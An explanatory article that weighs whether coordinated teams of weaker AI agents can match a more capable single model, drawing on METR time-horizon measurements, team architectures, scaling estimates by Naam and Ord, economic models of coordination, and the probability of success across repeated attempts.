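# Can many coordinated AI agents replace a more capable single model?

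## What task horizon, capability and agent teams mean

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. Several agents working on one task make up a team, whether or not they exchange messages. Companies were already selling products that use such teams in 2025. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, cites Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same question, and Anthropic's Claude Research, which gives different parts of a question to different copies of Claude.

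Suppose a software firm has a hard job and a budget that covers either one run of a stronger, more expensive model or twenty runs of a weaker one, with the agents dividing the work and sharing what they find. The twenty runs provide more total working time, but people disagree about whether they provide anything else. If a team only does the same kind of work faster and in larger amounts, the firm needs the stronger model for any job that is too hard for the weaker one. But if a team can also solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, the firm can use a team of weaker agents for some of those jobs.

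Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and providers usually charge by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at one time. The instructions, the files the model has opened and its own earlier output all have to fit in it, and long tasks fill it up. Epoch AI gives the example of a job with five independent subtasks. A single agent that does them in order starts the fifth with the text of the other four still in its context window, while five agents would each start with an almost empty one.

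Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how many tokens the model uses to work through a problem before it answers or acts. The firm could therefore run the weaker model once at higher effort instead. An equal-compute comparison accounts for this by giving the team and the single agent the same number of tokens or the same amount of money. Without such a rule, a test changes both how the agents are arranged and how much they use. According to Epoch AI, Claude Research used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent.

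Capability means how hard a problem a model can solve in a single run, regardless of the problem's length. It is difficult to measure directly, and much of the debate relies on a measure of length instead.

### METR's time horizon

An agent's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of task horizon.

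*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. Each task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a program can check. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 METR tasks and 26 models, reports that each task usually had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

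Then METR runs the agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In METR's original version, as Nguyen and Fithian write it out, the curve has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are two numbers fitted for each model. A larger α means a stronger model, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). To take invented numbers, with t in minutes, α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 give a 50% horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is about 1.39 and the same model's horizon drops to about 26 minutes. A horizon quoted without its success rate therefore means little.

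According to METR, the figure reflects how hard a task is, though people often misread it as how long an agent can run unattended. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The figure is also based on how long a newcomer would take, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

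Task horizons have grown very quickly. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 about 4 minutes. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5 at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

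By then the suite had too few long tasks for the newest models. The version METR (2026) released in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. The newest models failed few of the tasks, which leaves little data to fix the point where a model's fitted curve crosses 50%. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

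METR updated its task suite on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news outlet The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a human about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is the latest figure for a named model, but it is imprecise because Faisal gives no success rate and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

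The trend is better supported than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ.

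All of this concerns tasks with a good verifier, meaning a test, proof checker or judge that separates good results from bad. The November update also included tasks without an automatic verifier. In one, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

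Models appear to do worse on everyday work than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their staff's work. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 16 minutes and 41 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam extrapolated the METR-based horizons from a separate capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the direction of the gap fits METR's own findings that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when researchers graded the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

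### Length and difficulty

A task's length is different from its difficulty. Moving a thousand source files to a new version of a programming library would take a programmer weeks, but it is easy because each file needs only a small, routine change. Proving a theorem can be hard even if the proof fits on one page and takes an hour to write down, because it may depend on a single idea that most people who try will never have.

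Twenty copies of a modest model are clearly suited to the migration, with fifty files each, but little of the proof can be divided among them. If one copy has no chance of finding the idea, nineteen more working alone have none either, and whether they would do better by comparing notes is a large part of the dispute. Even in the migration, small error rates compound. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each file right has only about a 37% chance of finishing all 1,000 without an error. The half-life model of long tasks describes this kind of compounding.

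METR would probably not count the migration as a long task. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could easily split the work. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. So if the thousand files are independent, a team whose members each have a one-hour horizon could migrate them all without being more capable than one member. Teams become relevant to this debate when the files depend on one another, or when the job is debugging.

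Even with the splittable work excluded, the horizon mixes length and difficulty. METR rates each task only by how long it takes humans, and a task can take a long time because it has many steps or because one step is slow to find. The average also leaves out the people who failed. If half the people who try a problem solve it in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task, the same as an hour of routine editing that everyone finishes. When ErnestScribbler took the failed human attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

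Nguyen and Fithian looked for the same mismatch by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, then comparing it with the time humans take. The two correlate well overall, which is why the horizon is useful. But difficulty hardly rises for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

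Task horizons alone don't show why one model is better than another, and the reason affects whether a team of weaker models could replace the better one. Suppose the better model has a ten-hour horizon and the weaker one has a one-hour horizon. The better model may make fewer slips per step, in which case a team that checks its own work might catch up. Or it may find ideas that the weaker one misses, in which case checking will not help much.

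### Team arrangements

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a Google Research study of 180 agent configurations, sorts agent systems into one single-agent system and four kinds of team. The differences are easier to see in a concrete job, such as finding out why a company's website has become slow.

A single agent does everything in sequence and keeps one running memory. For example, it might check the database, then the network, then last week's code changes, and it can still use what it learned from the database when it reads the code.

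In the independent arrangement, several agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their results. Kim and Liu mean agents with different subtasks, so one would take the database and another the network. In a similar arrangement, every agent does the whole job, and the system keeps the best answer or merges the answers. Epoch AI places Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro in this second group.

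In the centralized arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator splits the task, hands out the parts and assembles the results. The workers report only to the orchestrator. If the database worker finds that the slowdown began on Tuesday, the orchestrator can tell the code worker to look at Tuesday's changes. The orchestrator can be a different model from its workers, which complicates the firm's choice. The firm could buy one strong model to direct nineteen weak ones instead of buying twenty weak ones, but a good result from that team would be less evidence of what the weak models can do.

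Agents in a decentralized team message each other directly and try to agree without an orchestrator. Kim and Liu's hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the workers message each other.

It also matters whether the agents change anything they share. The agents in Claude Research each look up their own part and don't change the others' work. Epoch AI points out that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, several agents can edit the same codebase, and their edits can conflict.

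### Separate attempts, shared work and two kinds of time

Two measures show how much a team gains from having more agents. Best@k is the best result from k agents working separately on the same problem. Team@k is the result when k agents work on that problem and share findings as they go. At the same k and the same spending, the difference between them is the value of sharing.

Best@k depends on a verifier. On a benchmark, the scoring program can pick the best of twenty attempts. A firm with twenty possible explanations for its slow website has to find the right one itself, and if it can't test them, having the right one among them helps little.

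More attempts raise the chance of at least one success, but only on tasks where a single attempt has some chance of succeeding. In METR's tests on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help on the tasks with mixed results. On the tasks it always failed, six runs per task are too few to tell whether the true chance of success is one in fifty or zero.

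Time also needs two measures. Serial time is the elapsed time taken by steps that must follow one another. Parallel time is the total agent-hours worked side by side, which can be many times the elapsed time. Suppose an orchestrator plans for one hour, twenty workers each spend three hours on their parts, and the orchestrator spends another hour combining the results. The job takes five hours, but the workers' stage contains 60 agent-hours of parallel time. Adding workers does not shorten the planning or the assembly, because both are serial.

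Agents spend some of the 60 agent-hours duplicating each other's work, waiting for results, reading messages and undoing conflicting changes. Coordination efficiency is the share of agent-hours left for useful work. If these losses take up 15 agent-hours, the efficiency is 75%, and the remaining 45 are still fifteen times what one agent could work in the same three hours.

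## The case that teams add time, and the case that they add capability

### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

The disagreement is older than today's agents. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a machine could far outperform human minds. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrated a difference in quality with the gap between people and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

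Bostrom expected that a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He expected a collective to do best on problems that split easily into parts its members can work on in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain. He considered quality superintelligence the most capable in one sense, because it could solve problems that were practically out of reach for the other two.

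Bostrom did not treat the boundaries as fixed, though. He thought any of the three could eventually build the others, and that a collective might become a single mind if its members were integrated closely enough. The current debate is largely about how far a team of language models can go in that direction.

In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom applied Bostrom's terms to language models, using figures for Meta's Llama 3. Meta trained the model on about 24,000 chips. Each chip can produce about 2,000 tokens per second, and devrandom assumed that one copy needs 40, so a chip can run 50 copies and the cluster can run 1.2 million. Devrandom argued that if the copies were as able as people, they would probably amount to a collective superintelligence, and that faster chips would add speed, but made no claim about quality. One commenter asked whether intelligence "stacks",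 so that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 would be as smart as a GPT-7, and thought it did not so far.

### The argument that teams add time

Naam (2026) makes the fullest case for this view in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* Naam argues that more agents are useful for speed but much less useful for intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. On harder problems, the gains from extra agents often shrink very quickly and may stop. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

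The essay's main evidence is a comparison of two sets of curves. One set comes from experiments that measured how the ability to solve harder problems grew with the number of agents. The other comes from models of AI research that predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Each curve is scaled so that its gain from one agent to ten counts as one unit. In the first chart, the experimental curves are far below the modeled ones at 100 agents. The second chart extends the curves to a billion agents, where the experimental ones are orders of magnitude lower.

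Three invented curves show why the gap grows so much. In each, the first tenfold increase in agents adds one unit of ability. If every later tenfold increase adds the same amount, 100 agents add 2 units and a billion add 9. If each adds half as much as the one before, 100 agents add 1.5 units and the total never exceeds 2. If ability grows with the square root of the number of agents, 100 agents add about 4 units and a billion add about 14,600. The three curves differ by less than a factor of three at 100 agents, so a modest measurement error there could change the billion-agent figure by a factor of thousands. The chart of 100 agents is therefore much better evidence than the extrapolation.

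The scaling also hides how large the first gain was. Once scaled, a curve that rises steeply up to ten agents and then flattens looks the same as one that barely rises before flattening. Naam's comparison supports a claim about diminishing returns, but a firm choosing between one agent and twenty also needs to know how much the first ten add.

Naam also cites OpenAI figures showing that researchers each used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This shows that much more AI activity can produce little more output. It is weaker evidence about teams, because the number of experiments also depends on how many computers are available.

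Naam acknowledges that experimental data is limited and that the returns may change. A breakthrough in how well agents split up problems would weaken the argument, though Naam suspects that the structure of machine-learning problems may limit how well they can be split. The essay also makes predictions about newly released data from Anthropic, which Naam treats as a natural experiment.

The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar conclusion with less extreme numbers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes Ord's essay "Swarm Scaling", which treats a team as another way to use computing power to run a model. In Ord's example, a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each team member used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time.

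Ord describes the loss with an exponent, λ. Multiplying the number of agents by N is worth as much as giving one agent N^λ times as many tokens. Ord estimates that ten times as many agents are worth 3 to 5 times as many tokens, which makes λ roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The loss compounds, so a thousandfold increase in agents is worth only 27 to 125 times as many tokens for one agent. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, because people in large groups get in each other's way.

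Ord and Naam agree that teams mainly save time, but their curves have different shapes, and Ord's never stops rising. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. So someone can share their view of teams and still expect very large ones to matter a great deal.

### Why copies may stop helping

The usual explanation for the shrinking gains is that the members of a team are often copies of one model. They had the same training, so they know the same things and tend to have the same blind spots. People hired from different firms bring different experience to a problem, while copies differ only in their instructions, what they have read during the job and the randomness in how they pick words.

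Suppose a firm has 100 hard problems. On 40 of them the model has a 30% chance of success at each attempt, and on the other 60 it always fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge. One agent solves 12 problems on average. Five agents working separately, with a verifier to pick out the right answers, solve about 33, and twenty solve almost all 40. The extra agents help by making more attempts at the problems the model can sometimes solve, but even a billion agents can't solve more than 40, because they all lack the same knowledge. This would produce the leveling-off that Naam describes.

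If shared blind spots are the cause, mixing models should help. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports an experiment in which a mixture of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than either model alone. GPT-4o relied more on what it had directly observed, while GPT-5.4 did more to work through alternative interpretations. Past a certain number of agents, each additional agent increased token use and made the result worse. Shared blind spots don't explain that decline, because they would only keep extra agents from helping. NTT Research points to rising communication overhead.

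Devrandom argues that identical copies of a model should work together better than people do, because each can understand what another has written and all of them can receive any improvement from further training at once. A commenter on the essay replied that 1.6 million identical twins might all share the same weaknesses. Both can be true, since copies could share what they know easily and still have little to tell each other.

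### The argument that teams add capability

The idea that intelligence can come from a group of less intelligent parts long predates language models. *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) traces it to *The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents. None of them can think, but they produce intelligence when joined "in certain very special ways". On his account, intelligence depends on how the agents are arranged, so simply having many of them would not be enough.

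Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three members of a Google research team, apply a similar idea to history in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new kinds of social unit, without any upgrade to the individual brain. Among primates, they say, intelligence grew with the size of the social group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, so nobody had to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could.

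The clearest example from Evans and colleagues is a Sumerian scribe who keeps grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system does for the wider economy. The system works anyway, so they consider it more intelligent than the scribe. If AI follows the same path, they argue, the way to make it more powerful is to build better societies of agents rather than a single enormous model. They imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, makes copies of itself, gives them different subtasks and combines the results. Any copy that gets stuck can do the same.

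Such a society would need institutions as well as agents. Evans and colleagues compare the society to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, no matter who fills them. They note that researchers have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and disagreement affect human groups, but that AI developers have used almost none of this work.

The historical argument shows that a group can do things that none of its members could do or even understand, but the members' own abilities mattered too. Humans developed writing and chimpanzees did not, however large their groups, so individual brains must have limited what the group could achieve. The firm with twenty cheap runs also needs to know how many agents it takes to make up for a weaker model, and the argument gives no way to work that out.

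Evans and colleagues also rely on their earlier study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which found that the models work through hard problems by simulating a conversation among several points of view that question and correct each other. By prompting for more of this conversation and amplifying it, they showed that it is one cause of the models' better accuracy. The behavior also increases when developers reward models only for correct answers. This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning. But it all happened within single runs of single models, so it may equally suggest that one agent can get the benefits of a debate without a team.

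*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. Scientists change their plans when they hear of other people's results, and Park and colleagues think agents can do the same while they are still working. One agent's observation can redirect another's search, and partial discoveries can add up to a result that no agent would have reached alone. They report that a team reliably solved a task that no single agent had solved, though they also say that sharing needs plenty of computing power and a clear measure of progress.

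Sharing partial progress could greatly raise a team's chance of solving a problem. Suppose a problem needs three insights in a row, and each agent has time for one try at each, with a 10% chance of success. A single agent has a 0.1% chance of finding all three. With twenty agents working separately, the chance that at least one finds all three is about 2%. If they share each insight as soon as one of them finds it, all twenty can try for the next, and the chance rises to about 68%, even though no individual agent has become more capable. This calculation assumes that agents can recognize a correct insight and that their tries are independent. Copies with shared blind spots would not fully meet the second assumption.

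Supporters of this view can also point to the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote and Anthropic published in September 2026. A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step. Two months later, Martin (2026) described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* how 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database had reproduced such a proof. Giansiracusa (2026) concludes in *AI Colonies Are Coming* that the frontier of AI has moved from what each model can do alone to what a colony of models can do together.

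### How each side answers the other

People who think teams add time can accept most of these successes and explain them differently. In the invented case, one agent that keeps each insight and makes up to twenty tries at the next has the same 68% chance, but needs longer. The same may apply to Fermat's Last Theorem, which the mathematician Andrew Wiles had already proved in the 1990s. Turning a known proof into a formal one is an enormous job, but it splits into many smaller statements, and a proof checker can test each one. Bostrom expected collectives to do well under these conditions.

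They can also reply that groups lose abilities as well as gain them. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects that the argument from human collective intelligence to AI collectives ignores collective stupidity, which is just as real. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four #598*, describe a supporting test in which Anthropic asked four agents to make a decision together. The shared evidence favored the wrong option, and only one or a few of the agents had the facts that favored the right one. After discussion, teams from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence did so nearly every time.

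That test kept the total evidence the same and changed only whether one agent had all of it or it was divided among the team. The test was designed to make the majority wrong, so the percentages don't apply to teamwork in general. But it shows that a team can have all the evidence it needs and still fail where one agent would succeed.

Larger groups can also make choices that their members would not make alone. The research group NERDS (2026), at the IT University of Copenhagen, had populations of agents play a game in which randomly paired agents each picked a word and earned a reward if the words matched. Some populations settled on a word that their members individually disliked. Bigger populations were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. The result is evidence that group behavior differs from individual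 behavior, but it doesn't show that groups reason badly, since no word was the correct one.

Evans and colleagues described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of the societies they have in mind. According to *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence*, a news brief from the company Tech Jack Solutions, researchers tested the network's reportedly two million agents on complex reasoning tasks, and the network did no better than a single leading model. This is evidence against the idea that having many agents is enough to produce intelligence, but weaker evidence against Evans and colleagues' main proposal, which is to design roles and institutions that a social network lacks.

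Those who think teams add capability reply that these failures come from bad coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents already work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but stumble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. If coordinating with peers is a skill, developers can train it, and curves measured on today's teams will underestimate how well later teams will perform. In Anthropic's four-agent test, one model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise replies to Ord that the returns to larger teams could grow as people learn to make agents coordinate productively.

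The Mythos 5 result is awkward for the firm with the cheap models, however, because the team that coordinated well was made of copies of an unusually strong model. If coordination depends on the ability of the members, weaker models will be worse at coordinating, which was supposed to make up for their weakness. Azhar and Warren say that nobody knows why Mythos 5 did better, so this remains a guess.

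A second reply is that a single agent making twenty tries matches the team only if it can use all that extra time. Its context window fills up, and it may keep returning to an approach that has already failed, whereas a team can assign different approaches to its members from the start. And if a job would take one agent five years but a team three months, a firm with a deadline may care little whether the team has added capability or only time.

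Part of the dispute is about what to compare a team with. A team that only adds working time can still solve more problems than one agent with the same deadline. To show that a team adds something besides time, researchers need to compare it with a single agent that runs the same model and uses the same total compute. In a thought experiment in *Intelligence explosion*, one country has a million researchers and one year, and a competing country has a million researchers smarter than Einstein and 100 years. The second country would obviously win, but the result wouldn't show how much was due to talent and how much to time.

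### The points in dispute

The two views lead to different expectations on seven factual questions:

1. **Do intelligence, coordination and parallel time multiply?** If they do, enough parallel time can make up for almost any shortage of intelligence. If some problems require a minimum level of intelligence, no amount of time will.
2. **With the same number of tokens, does a team beat one agent?** Ord's estimate implies that the single agent wins as long as it can make use of the tokens. The capability view needs at least some kinds of problem on which the team wins.
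3. **Can a team of weaker models match a stronger single model?** Shared blind spots suggest that it will fall short wherever the weaker models lack the necessary knowledge or ideas.
4. **Can agents that share findings solve what separate attempts cannot?** Park and colleagues say they can. It is less clear whether one agent working for longer could do the same.
5. **Does dividing a long task let agents finish work beyond one agent's horizon?** Kim and Liu found that coordination raised performance by 81% on a financial task with separable parts and lowered it by 70% on a planning task whose steps had to follow one another. Much depends on which of the two long real-world tasks resemble.
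6. **How many agents can usefully work at once?** NTT Research found a peak after which more agents did harm, while Evans and colleagues write of societies with billions of members.
7. **Can more AI researchers stand in for better ones?** Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on the answer. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, already allow for diminishing returns to parallel work, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers a ceiling on how much research can usefully go on in parallel.

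## Intelligence times coordination times parallel time: what the product predicts

A third view is that intelligence, coordination and parallel time multiply. Under this view, teams add only working time, but that time can substitute for intelligence, so the firm can make up for a weaker model by running more copies, as long as they coordinate well enough. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, made a similar argument when it launched a product that puts 100 agents on one job. It attributed the limits of AI reasoning to having a single agent do everything in sequence, and said the question "isn't really about intelligence". *SwarmSys* (2025), a paper on agent teams without an orchestrator, concludes that "scaling coordination can substitute for model scaling".

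An economic model from Google DeepMind comes closest to turning this view into an equation. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, write the output of a firm, whether its workers are humans or AIs, as a level multiplied by a scale. The level depends on how competent the members are at the work itself. The scale depends on how many members there are and how well they coordinate. A simplified version of their formula makes the argument about agent teams exact:

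W = q × c(n) × n × t

W is the useful work a team does, q is the useful work one agent does per hour, n is the number of agents and t is the elapsed hours. Coordination efficiency, c(n), is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on team size. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) offers a similar rule of thumb, that extra agents bring diminishing returns when "orchestration efficiency" is too low.

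### When more agents make up for a weaker model

Suppose the firm's stronger model does five units of work per hour and the weaker one does one. In three hours, the stronger model does 15 units. Twenty copies of the weaker model, with a coordination efficiency c(n) of 75%, do 1 × 0.75 × 20 × 3 = 45 units. To match the stronger model in the same time, a team needs c(n) × n to be at least the ratio of the two models' hourly output, which is five here. Efficiency could fall to 25% before the team lost its lead. But if the stronger model were thirty times as productive as the weaker one, twenty agents could not match it even with perfect coordination.

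Doubling a team increases its output only if efficiency falls by less than half. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that when a team grew from 10 agents to 20, a score called pipeline efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. If that score were c(n), twenty Gemini agents would do about 47% more work than ten, while twenty o3-mini agents would do slightly less than ten. But the score isn't quite c(n), and most of the models completed more tasks in total with the larger team.

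Toby Ord's estimate gives a smoother curve. He estimated that running n agents is worth as much as giving one agent between n^0.5 and n^0.7 times as many tokens. If useful work rises in proportion to tokens, matching a model five times as productive takes between 10 and 25 agents, and matching one a hundred times as productive takes between about 720 and 10,000. The number of agents needed rises steeply, but some number is always enough.

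That changes if any factor is close to zero. A team that loses 99% of its time to duplicated work and messages needs 100 agents to do the work of one. Adding more agents also doesn't help if a single agent does no useful work on the task.

### Are the factors really separate?

The product is most useful if a developer can measure each factor separately and then multiply them. Imas and colleagues build this separation into their model. Output per member rises at first as a firm grows, because members can divide the work, and then falls as coordinating takes up more of their attention. In their worked example it peaks at a size of

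m* = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

where y is the members' average ability to coordinate. If y is 0.75, the best size is six members, and if y is 0.9 it is about sixteen. Competence does not appear in the formula, so a team of smarter agents produces more at every size, but its best size stays the same. If y is above 1, there is no best size, and each member produces more the larger the firm gets. Imas and colleagues think that copies of one model might eventually reach this point, because they can pass each other their complete working state and don't have careers of their own to look after. They describe current models as still fairly poor at coordinating.

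Experiments suggest that intelligence and coordination are harder to separate than the product implies. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of Kim and Liu's study, varied the model and the team's structure while keeping the prompts, tools and compute budget the same. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. A team may therefore add less when the model is stronger, although Anthropic's four-agent test suggests that a stronger model may also be better at teamwork. A developer who measures c(n) with one model can't assume that it will be the same for another.

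Capping c(n) at 1 may also be too pessimistic. In Imas and colleagues' example, six programmers produce 21.8 units in total when working separately and 29.8 as one firm, a coordination efficiency of 137%, because each can concentrate on part of the work. These numbers come from a model rather than measurements, but agents could gain in a similar way, since each would have less text to keep in its context window.

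The formula also treats agents and hours as interchangeable, so 100 agents working for one hour should produce as much as one agent working for 100 hours. Cotra points out that a typical one-hour task, such as debugging one failing test, is nearly impossible to split. The work would go badly if one person wrote a print statement, another read the error message and a third changed the line of code.

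Larger projects can have the same problem. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulated teams working through a network of steps, where each step can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. Chai based the networks on two real AI research projects that searched for better ways to train a language model and an image generator. The best result lay 94% of the way down the network in the first project and 92% in the second. More agents can explore more branches at once, but getting that far down still requires completing a long series of steps in order.

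### Tasks with one hard step

The most serious problem with the product is that q is a rate, so a more intelligent agent is treated as one that gets more done per hour. That is reasonable for moving files to a new library. But if a proof depends on a single idea, an agent that hasn't found it may have done no useful work, however many hours it has spent.

For a task like this, the relevant number is p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that an attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that k separate attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

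P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a perfect verifier picks the right answer. P is then the expected value of best@k, which Park and colleagues describe as a standard way to use extra computing power when a verifier is available.

Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon published this formula in 1955, in "Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems", to predict how often groups of people would solve puzzles. Marjorie Shaw had found in 1932 that groups of four solved such puzzles more often than individuals, and she thought this was because the members caught each other's mistakes. Lorge and Solomon showed that groups would have an advantage even if their members didn't help each other, because a group succeeds whenever at least one member would have succeeded alone.

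The number of attempts needed rises quickly as p falls:

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 7 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

While success is unlikely, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, as the product predicts. When p is 0.1%, twenty attempts give almost exactly twenty times the chance of one. The returns shrink only once success becomes likely. A stronger model with a 50% chance of success is 500 times as likely to succeed as a weaker one with a 0.1% chance, but the weaker model needs 693 attempts to match it. That is a lot of attempts, but they can still make up for the weaker model's lower intelligence. This is impossible only when p is zero.

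It therefore matters a lot whether p is tiny or zero, and average success rates don't show which it is. The curve that METR fits to success rates never reaches zero. For the invented model from the explanation of METR's method, which had a horizon of 128 minutes, the curve gives a 12% chance of success on a task ten times as long as that horizon and a 1.8% chance on one a hundred times as long. If those chances applied to every task of that length, six attempts would extend the model's 50% horizon tenfold, and 38 would extend it a hundredfold. That would be a very cheap substitute for a better model. But a 1.8% average could also mean that the model always succeeds on about one task in fifty and never on the others, in which case extra attempts wouldn't help.

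The value of p can't be inferred from a single success by a large team either. The introduction to Naam's essay says that people widely attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, to a large swarm of agents, and the press coverage it links to puts the number at 10,000. If the agents had worked separately, each would have needed only about a 0.007% chance of success to give the swarm an even chance. But the result is also consistent with far fewer agents running a much stronger model. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, whom Imas and colleagues cite, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what single agents can do over long periods.

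The verifier also has to get better as p falls. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. When p is 5%, about 84% of the answers it accepts are correct. When p is 0.1%, only about 9% are, because there are many more wrong answers for each correct one. A proof checker can be accurate enough for such a low p, but a firm that has to judge 693 business plans probably can't.

### When attempts fail together

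The formula also overstates what copies of one model can do, because shared blind spots make them fail on the same problems. Suppose the model's average success rate on a set of problems is 5%. If the chance is 5% on every problem, 14 attempts at each will solve about half of them. If the chance is 10% on half the problems and zero on the rest, the average is the same, but 14 attempts at each will solve only about 39% of them. For a given average, repeated attempts are always less useful when the chance of success varies between problems.

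People vary too, but this affects Lorge and Solomon's prediction less. Suppose that 5% of people can always solve a puzzle and everyone else never can. A group of 14 strangers still has about an even chance of including someone who can, because each member is a separate draw from the population. Adding a copy of a model is more like asking the same person again.

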